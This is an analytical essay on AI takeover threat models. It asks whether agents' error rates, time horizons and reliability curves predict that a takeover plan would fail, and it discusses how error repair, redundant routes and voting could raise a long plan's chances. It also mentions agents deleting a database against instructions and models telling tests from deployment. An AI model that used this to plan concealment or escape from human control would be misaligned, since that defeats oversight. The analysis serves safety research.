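# Do errors on narrow tasks predict errors on the tasks needed for a takeover plan?

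## What is the inference, and what would a takeover plan require?

Some AI safety researchers worry that AI systems could one day irreversibly take control from humans. Yet the AI systems people use every day make many mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against its instructions, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Such mistakes raise the question of whether similar errors would also spoil a takeover attempt.

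Some people expect AI systems that make errors on narrow tasks to make errors in a takeover plan too, and find this reassuring. Others infer danger from the same systems' high test scores. Both groups draw conclusions about a takeover plan from performance on narrow tasks. Narrow tasks, such as coding problems or factual questions, are bounded and well specified, and have a known standard of success. A takeover plan is a long course of action by which one or more AI systems would gain irreversible control.

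### The two inferences

The reassuring inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems often make errors on narrow tasks.
2. Whatever causes those errors will still operate when a system attempts a takeover plan.
3. A takeover plan is long and difficult, and a few serious errors would ruin it.
4. So a takeover attempt would probably fail.

*The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the causes of error persist. All complex software has bugs and all humans and animals have mental flaws, so the default assumption should be that an artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can) will have flaws too. Developers will remove the flaws that hurt a system at its main work, while flaws elsewhere survive. The essay's example is the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose belief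 in wild conspiracy theories did not hurt his chess. Developers do not build systems to conquer the planet, so one should expect flaws to remain in a system's ability to do that. The essay adds that any plan for conquest would contain steps that calculation alone could not settle in advance. The system would have to experiment, which takes time, produces mistakes and gives humans a chance to notice.

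A reader replied in the comments that companies will want AI systems for strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering, persuasion and running large organisations, and that taking control of humanity overlaps with managing a multinational corporation much more than chess overlaps with judging conspiracy theories. If so, commercial pressure would lead developers to fix many of the flaws that could make a takeover plan fail, and the Fischer example would be much weaker. How much weaker depends on how many steps of the plan resemble work that companies want AI to do.

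The alarming inference starts from successes:

1. AI systems score highly on many narrow tasks, and the scores keep rising.
2. A takeover plan draws on the abilities that those tasks test.
3. A system that does well on the tests will also do well when it must combine those abilities over a long and unfamiliar course of action.
4. So a system with high enough scores could carry out a takeover plan.

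People seldom write this argument out in full, but parts of it are common. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can finish to the arrival of a "superhuman coder". That forecast is about programming, and it takes further steps to get from there to a takeover plan. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this kind of inference in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but they argue that this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter and leaves out skills that are hard to test. This is a problem of construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends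 to resemble real professional work.

Both inferences assume that performance on narrow tasks predicts performance on a takeover plan. Anyone who accepts this assumption for errors but not for successes, or the other way round, should give a reason. One possible reason is that a long plan may need nearly every step to go right, in which case one weakness outweighs many strengths. Another is that developers may remove errors fastest in the fields that a plan would use.

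The errors also come from existing systems, whereas most accounts of takeover concern stronger systems that do not exist yet, so the reassuring inference depends on errors persisting as systems improve. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post on an online forum, predicts that they will persist but does not present this as reassuring, since a very powerful system could also kill people by accident. One reader of the post pointed out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and that mistakes of this kind hardly affect humans' ability to prevail over chimpanzees. The inference therefore requires errors that are frequent and serious enough, relative to the strength of the opposition, to make a takeover attempt fail.

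### Capability, reliability and kinds of failure

"Error" covers several different things. For an AI agent that books train journeys for an office, capability is whether it can book a journey with three changes on at least some attempts. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds when people repeat the same or similar requests. A random failure may not recur on another try, as when the agent types the wrong date once and gets it right when someone asks again. A systematic failure recurs on nearly every attempt because the system lacks something the task needs. For example, the agent might never be able to book a journey across a border because it has no information that the foreign railway requires passport details.

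A time horizon measures capability and reliability together. It is the task length, in human working time, at which a statistical model predicts that a system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the model predicts that the agent will get half of its bookings right when each would take a skilled clerk an hour, the agent's 50% time horizon for bookings is one hour.

An average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are random or systematic. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. Two agents with 50% accuracy can then have very different consistency. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half has a p of 1 or 0 on every task, so its consistency is 1. An agent that succeeds on half its runs of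 every task has p = 0.5 throughout, so its consistency is 0. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and predictability, improved only a little while accuracy rose. They tested natural variation and accidental faults but not adversarial attacks, so the test conditions were much easier than those of a takeover plan.

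Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come closest to an experimental version of the reassuring inference. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if every failure is inconsistent. They tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety, generally drawing at least 30 answers per question. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of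 a wrong goal.

The result supports the reassuring inference less than it may seem to. Error-incoherence is a share of the errors, not a count, so a model can make fewer errors overall while its incoherence rises. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors throughout. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was quite noisy. Combining several attempts also reduced the incoherence, as one would expect if failures vary from try to try. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a takeover plan would resemble the tested tasks only in small part.

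### What "predict" can mean

Someone who asks whether errors on narrow tasks predict errors on a takeover plan may want to know which of several systems would do better at the plan's tasks, how often a particular system would succeed at them, or which steps that system would get wrong.

A test can rank systems perfectly on another task without showing how often they succeed at it. Suppose that, for every system on the market, the success rate at negotiating contracts is one tenth of its score on a coding test. The correlation between the two is then 1, and the coding test ranks the negotiators perfectly. But a buyer who sees a coding score of 90% and expects similar success in negotiations will be wrong by a factor of ten, because the true rate is 9%. The buyer can't discover this from coding scores alone, however many there are. Someone has to measure success at negotiation at least once,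 and nobody has such a measurement for a takeover plan.

We also can't tell from a system's success rate where its errors occur. The negotiator that succeeds 9% of the time might get the same clause wrong in every failed contract, or a different one each time.

The inferences that a system "would probably fail" at a takeover plan and that it "could carry out" one are both claims about how likely that system is to complete that kind of plan. Correlations between test scores, however strong, do not establish that likelihood. People who design defences care more about where a system fails than how often. If they count on it to make mistakes at a particular point, such as hiding its tracks, they need to know that it is bad at that point, and a low average score on other tasks does not show this.

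### The abilities a plan would draw on

Three texts from 2021 and 2022 set out most of what later writers assume. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world. Those models are reasonably accurate about what would result from gaining power over humans.

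In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company that trains one model to do the remote work of a scientist and then deploys a vast number of copies. The model understands the world broadly enough to handle new situations, makes creative long-range plans, and knows a lot about its own training and the people who oversee it.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that a takeover would not require the superhuman powers of hacking, manipulation and invention that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes. By the estimates he uses, the computing power that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

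The accounts differ in emphasis, but together they name these abilities:

- Technical operations, such as breaking into computer systems and controlling automated factories, vehicles or weapons. Carlsmith notes that skill at hacking counts only relative to the defences of its own time.
- Acquiring resources, above all money and computing power. Advanced technology may also be necessary, and developing it can take laboratories, workers and physical experiments.
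- Persuasion, which includes hiring people, making them promises, deceiving or threatening them, and influencing politics more widely.
- Planning against opponents. A system would have to hide what it was doing, judge how humans would respond, and wait until it expected to succeed.
- Coordination among copies of one system, or among different systems, possibly with different goals.

Carlsmith offers his list partly to caution that moving from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial". He points out that the outcome depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's ability. Humans may by then have capable AI systems on their side. He also notes that a system need not beat humans in every relevant field, so a weakness in one field does not necessarily rule out a plan that avoids it.

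The plan's difficulty therefore varies between accounts, and so does the strength of the reassuring inference. *The bullseye framework* criticizes a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that has four or five extremely hard steps, including the invention of microscopic factories. Present-day coding errors give only a general reason to doubt that an AI could complete a step like that. Karnofsky's version requires no individual skill beyond that of talented people. More of its steps look like ordinary work, so ordinary error rates are more relevant to it, although no everyday task closely resembles secrecy and coordination on that scale.

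The accounts also differ in pace. In Cotra's story, humans gradually lose understanding and control as the copies speed up research, and the system openly attempts a takeover only when it expects to win. Karnofsky's systems mostly behave well and grow in number until they can act together. Carlsmith allows that AI systems could rely heavily on peaceful means, providing valuable goods and services. He also allows that many competing systems could leave humans without power even though no single system rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that humans might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

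In a gradual takeover, much of the plan is ordinary work, and a system that does this work badly may never receive the authority the plan requires. But a gradual takeover also leaves time to correct mistakes. A sudden attempt depends more on steps that the system has never practised in earnest. Humans might treat a failed attempt as a warning, but what happens after a failure is a separate question.

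### Why the evidence is indirect

No one can measure the success rate of a takeover plan by running it many times. A real attempt that succeeded would by definition be irreversible. A staged attempt would lack the governments, companies and rival AI systems whose reactions decide the outcome, and the system might realise that it was in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experimental evidence that some models can already tell testing from deployment. Another obstacle, in Cotra's account, is that the situations in which a system takes its most important actions differ systematically from those in its training. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. In her story it happens at deployment, just as human control begins to weaken.

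Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are tests that resemble part of something they cannot test directly. They can measure how well a system breaks into a practice network or copies itself to another machine. It is less clear what such results imply for a whole plan, because abilities may interact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this uncertainty among the gaps in the evidence, along with a shortage of detailed threat models, and concludes that the evidence is not yet sufficient to determine reliably whether and how present capabilities would generalise to loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus* judged in August 2026 that current capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, and described the recent empirical work as evidence about particular component capabilities.

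*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available evaluations and scored their validity as evidence for the properties that threat models require. It found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, and attributed this to immature evaluation science rather than low risk.

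## How do small error rates add up over a long plan?

The reassuring inference holds that a takeover plan is long and that a few serious errors would ruin it. The simplest way to put numbers on this is to suppose that a plan has n steps and that all of them must go right. Suppose also that each step goes right with the same probability p, whatever happened at earlier steps. The probabilities then multiply:

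P(plan succeeds) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

A system that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, but only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000.

| Chance that one step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When errors are rare, a plan's chance of success depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n × (1 − p). A plan with one expected error succeeds about 37% of the time, whether it has 100 steps or 10,000.

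The formula can also support the alarming inference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for H, the number of steps that a system can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step plan. A system with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing a 693-step plan, although the two would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps. For a 50% chance of completing a 1,000-step plan, a system needs a per-step error rate of about 0.07%. For a 10% chance, the error rate can be as high as about 0.23%.

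### Failure per minute of work

These results depend on what counts as a step. A 1% error rate is excellent if each step would take a skilled person a day, and poor if it would take a minute. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring tasks in human working time. He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing is the same in every minute of human work that a task contains. This gives

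S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, and T50 is the system's 50% time horizon. T50 works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If a system has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. If a takeover plan contained 2,000 hours of human work, about one person's working year, this system's chance of completing it would be 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. To have an 80% chance, a system would need a 50% horizon of about three working years.

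Ord fitted the formula to results that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had collected on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. He judged that exponential curves fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the 0.32 predicted by a constant hazard, given the noise in the data. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with about three times under a constant hazard.

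Ord called the evidence only suggestive and said a formal statistical comparison was still to be done. He did not know whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks. METR's tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents, and had loose limits on resources. A takeover plan would differ in all three respects. He also noticed that human success fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. This may be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but the graph also pooled people of different abilities, which could produce the same slower decline.

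### Repairable errors, final errors and optional steps

The simple formula assumes that any error ruins the plan. Suppose instead that a system makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 95% of its errors before they do any damage. The chance that a step ruins the plan is then 1% × 5% = 0.05%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the system repairs 80% of its errors, the chance of completing the plan is about 14%, and if it repairs half, it is about 0.7%. All of these systems would get the same score on a test that counted every error, repaired or not.

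The evidence on whether agents can repair their own errors is mixed. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than an older GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, mostly small or a few generations old, on synthetic tasks and found that they rarely recovered from errors. Repair also requires some sign that something has gone wrong. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, but a system that has made an official suspicious may not find out until the official acts.

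Some errors, such as sending a message that reveals the plan, can't be undone even if the system notices them at once. Suppose that errors on 50 of the 1,000 steps can't be undone, and that the system repairs 95% of its errors on the other 950. The plan's chance of success is then 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9995⁹⁵⁰, or about 38%. Repairing every error on the other 950 steps would raise it only to about 60%, because the system could still fail on one of the 50.

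Other steps matter less than the formula assumes. If a system can skip 900 of the 1,000 steps without harm, only 100 steps count, and the chance of success is 37% without any repair. There may also be more than one way to complete a step. A system that needs computing power might rent it or steal it, and would fail only if neither worked. If each route fails 1% of the time independently, both fail 0.01% of the time, and a plan with 1,000 such steps succeeds about 90% of the time. But the routes may fail together. If a bank freezes the system's money and alerts investigators, both renting and stealing become harder.

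### Error rates that vary

Even if every step is necessary and no error can be repaired, the chance of completing a plan depends on how errors are distributed across runs as well as on the average error rate. Suppose half of a system's runs contain no errors, while the other half have a 2% error rate at every step, perhaps because the system misunderstood its instructions at the start. The average error rate is 1%, and about half of all runs complete 1,000 steps. If every run had the same 1% error rate at each step, only 0.004% would.

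Errors can also be systematic, occurring at particular steps. If a system always fails at the same ten steps of a 1,000-step plan and never fails at the others, its average error rate is again 1%, but it never completes the plan. At the other extreme, a system might fail at every step in 1% of its runs and at no step in the rest. Its average error rate is also 1%, but it has a 99% chance of completing the plan. So on a plan of this length, a system with an average error rate of 1% could have any chance of success from 0 to 99%.

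Mittal's results may be a real example of this. The average per-step reliability was 0.61, and 0.61⁸ is about 2%, yet Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks. Both figures can be right if the projection averages over many model-task pairs, some of which almost never fail.

Mixtures also make it hard to tell whether a system becomes more reliable as it works. In the example with two kinds of run, 88% of the runs that survive the first 100 steps are of the error-free kind. The error rate therefore falls from 1% among all runs at the start to about 0.23% among the survivors, although no individual run has improved. Ord mentions this effect in a footnote, noting that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of work.

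In February 2026 Ord revised his hypothesis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the constant-hazard formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

In a Weibull curve, the hazard, or the risk of failing at each moment given no failure so far, is constant if the parameter k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model. Ord puts most AI agents at about 0.6 and humans at about 0.37. The value of k matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 50%. On a task ten times as long as that horizon, a constant hazard gives a 0.1% chance of success, and a k of 0.6 gives about 6%. Lowering k from 1 to 0.6 also makes very high reliability harder to reach, because the 99%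 horizon shrinks from about 1/70 of the 50% horizon to less than 1/1,000. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer than the Weibull's, so Ord describes such horizons as "deeply uncertain".

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can look the same whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises, provided that the tasks differ suitably in difficulty. Zhao therefore argues that the curve alone cannot show that the hazard falls during a task. Repeated attempts at each task give more information because, at the same average success rate, two attempts both succeed more often if a system always solves the same tasks than if its failures are random. Using repeated runs in METR's data, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard, and found evidence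 against one for some of the strongest models. The evidence against a falling hazard depends on several assumptions, including that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task.

Zhao then tested that assumption and found it failed. The open model Qwen3-8B had to do a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. In one experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a larger drop. The per-step success rate p can therefore depend on the length of the plan, and tests on short tasks may overstate it for long ones.

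Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a small dictionary. They then edited each model's record of its earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at its hundredth turn. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. In Mittal's long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

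These experiments all used simple tasks, and the models they tested are well behind the best of late 2026. They give good reason to doubt that error rates stay constant, but they can't show how the rate would change during a takeover plan.

### A million steps without an error

In another of Zhao's tests, the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, along with the correct result of step 24. Its error rate returned to about that of a short task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had already taken this approach to an extreme by giving each step to a separate language model call.

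The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, a little over a million. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

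Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Each call received the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. It repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed that answer to the next call. The system completed all the moves without an error.

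Voting works because it turns a small error rate into a much smaller one. If an answer is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of choosing the wrong answer at a step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million. The chance that a 1,000-step plan succeeds then rises from 0.004% to 99.9%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical.

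But the steps have to be small. If each call produced many moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the computation needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. The steps also have to be easy to compare. Each position in the puzzle has one correct next move under the given strategy, so the system could count votes by matching identical answers. The researchers knew the correct moves in advance, which let them estimate the error rate and choose the number of votes before the full run.

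For voting to work, the right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step, because one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead lowers that to less than 2%. Meyerson and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. The first two votes were both wrong at more steps than expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these correlated errors.

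The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether a system can carry out a plan. They point out that forming plans is more open-ended and may involve uncertainty that voting can't remove. Their method might suit some parts of a takeover plan, such as writing a program whose output the system can test. But if a system has to decide whether a human accomplice will keep a secret, ten matching answers would show that the model is consistent, and they could still all be wrong.

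In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute accurately if each of its components sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had observed that animal brains manage long computations with noisy parts. His basic method was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. If each copy independently errs 1% of the time and the vote is always counted correctly, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

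In von Neumann's machines, the component that took the vote could fail too. He showed that majority voting can control errors only if each component fails less than one sixth of the time, and his full proof required a rate below 0.73%. Above one sixth, repeated voting makes the output increasingly random. Reliability could also require a very large number of components. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors, and assumed a component error rate of 0.5%. His second method, which replaces each wire with a bundle of wires, would have needed about 14,000 wires per bundle. Meyerson and colleagues needed only a few votes per step, partly because they used an ordinary program to count the votes, which almost never miscounts. Both approaches rely on errors being mostly independent. Von Neumann called his assumption of a fixed error rate unrealistic,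 and warned that a machine could preserve and repeat its mistakes.

### What a per-step error rate leaves out

A per-step error rate alone does not fix a plan's chance of success. To calculate that chance, one would also need to know:

- how many steps the plan has, how large they are, and how many of them the system could skip or replace
- how the error rate varies between steps and between runs, and whether it rises with the length of the plan or after an earlier error
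- what share of errors the system would notice and repair in time
- how many steps are final, and how often the system fails at those steps in particular
- which steps the system could divide into small parts and check before acting
- whether the system could try again after a failure, and whether other attempts or copies would make the same errors

No one has measured these quantities for a takeover plan. Most of them also depend on which plan the system chooses.

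## Does success on short tasks predict success on long ones?

Researchers have measured how often AI systems succeed at software tasks that take people from a second to about 30 hours. Nearly every system tested succeeds less often on longer tasks, and the systems that do best on short tasks usually do best on long ones too. But a system's score on short tasks is a poor predictor of how steeply its success rate will fall as tasks get longer, and the studies differ on the shape of the decline.

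### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity in more than 800 attempts at tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Its staff estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed. One of the shortest tasks, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Converting data to a new format by working out the rules from examples takes about an hour. Getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

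An AI agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR scores each run as a success or a failure. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

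A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that 1,000 one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't be split so easily, as when each repair to a complex system reveals a new problem. By that definition, a takeover plan that would take a person 2,000 hours might consist of many short tasks and a few long ones.

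### The 50% and 80% horizons

If the hazard were constant, a system's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was fairly close, with a ratio of 0.25. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the same ratio for Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger Anthropic model from early 2026, under several ways of fitting the curve.

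| Model and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original method | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard method, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
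| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only, corrected for noisy task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.19 |

Every ratio is below 0.32. The lowest, 0.10, is due in large part to METR's method. Both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The ratio equals (1/4)^(1/β) and depends only on the slope, β. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the slope, because the curve would otherwise predict almost certain success there. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results.

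Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. If METR lists a four-hour task as one hour, the agent's failures on it count as failures on a one-hour task. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, but it brings the ratio to about 0.2 under several kinds of curve.

A ratio of 0.2 means that the success rate falls more gradually with task length than it would if the hazard were constant. Zhao showed that this can happen even if the risk of failure doesn't fall as an agent works through a task.

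The two curves differ greatly when extrapolated to a long plan. On a task ten times as long as Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, METR's standard curve gives about a 20% chance of success, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. On a 2,000-hour task, it gives about 5%, compared with effectively zero. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so no result supports either curve at 2,000 hours.

Fitting more flexible curves still leaves the horizons uncertain. METR tried 11 alternatives for Opus 4.6, including a spline, which joins many short curves and so assumes little about the overall shape. The 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. METR also checked how well each method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but several other methods, including a Weibull curve, did about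 as well.

### Tasks that a system always or never solves

An agent with 50% accuracy might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might succeed half the time on every task. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, and rose to 3 hours 34 minutes when METR enlarged its set of tasks.

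Suppose a plan requires a system to complete ten randomly chosen tasks of this length. With one attempt at each task, its chance of completing the plan is about 0.1%, whether every task has a 50% chance of success or the tasks follow GPT-5's pattern. If the system gets five attempts at each task and can reliably tell when it has succeeded, its chance rises to 73% when every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance is only 1.5% when the tasks follow GPT-5's pattern, with a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, because there is a 98% chance that the plan includes at least one task the system never solves, however many attempts it gets.

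Both systems have the same average error rate, so the average doesn't reveal this obstacle. People who rely on the reassuring inference would have to show that every workable takeover plan contains a task the system can never do. A system that knew its own weaknesses could look for a plan without such a task, so choosing the ten tasks at random probably understates its chances of success.

"Never" also means only that the system failed every run METR made. A system that solves a task 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing six runs in a row. A newer model may also solve a task that an older one always failed. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of one machine-learning task that Opus 4.6 solved every time. On another task, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 solved 83% of its runs. On a third task, both models failed every run.

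*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success across tasks. If one model fails a task, another is therefore more likely to fail it too, so switching to a different model of the same generation may help less than one would hope.

### Experiments that vary task length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 99 tasks in each of four length groups. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two agent set-ups, making 23,392 completed runs. These are success rates in the simpler set-up:

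| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |

Short tasks separated strong models from weak ones quite well in the study by Khanal and colleagues. The same four models led on the shortest and longest tasks, and the rank correlation between the two across all ten models is about 0.8. Khanal and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changed. GLM-4.5 Air was first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. But the top four models were within two percentage points of one another on the shortest tasks, which is less than the margin of error.

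Short-task scores were much worse at predicting success rates on long tasks. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest.

Some of the decline may come from the set-up. The researchers stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which probably affected long tasks more. The second set-up gave the agents a place to keep notes, but this helped none of the ten models there and made six of them worse.

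The decline also depended on the kind of task. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document-processing score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes often need four to eight actions from an agent, whereas software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. An agent can read a long document in one action, so the time a task takes people can overstate how many chances the agent has to make a mistake.

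*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* avoids this problem by counting steps. Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, with 10,664 runs in the analysis. He checked whether success fell with task length along the geometric curve pⁿ, in a straight line, or suddenly at some threshold. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

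The geometric law fits poorly on the task most like real agent work. In this task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each link before it could look for the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on all the two-step and four-step chains and on 87% of the eight-step chains. The geometric law would predict success on about 76% of the sixteen-step chains, but the model succeeded on 13%. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight. Testing these two models only up to four steps would have revealed no errors.

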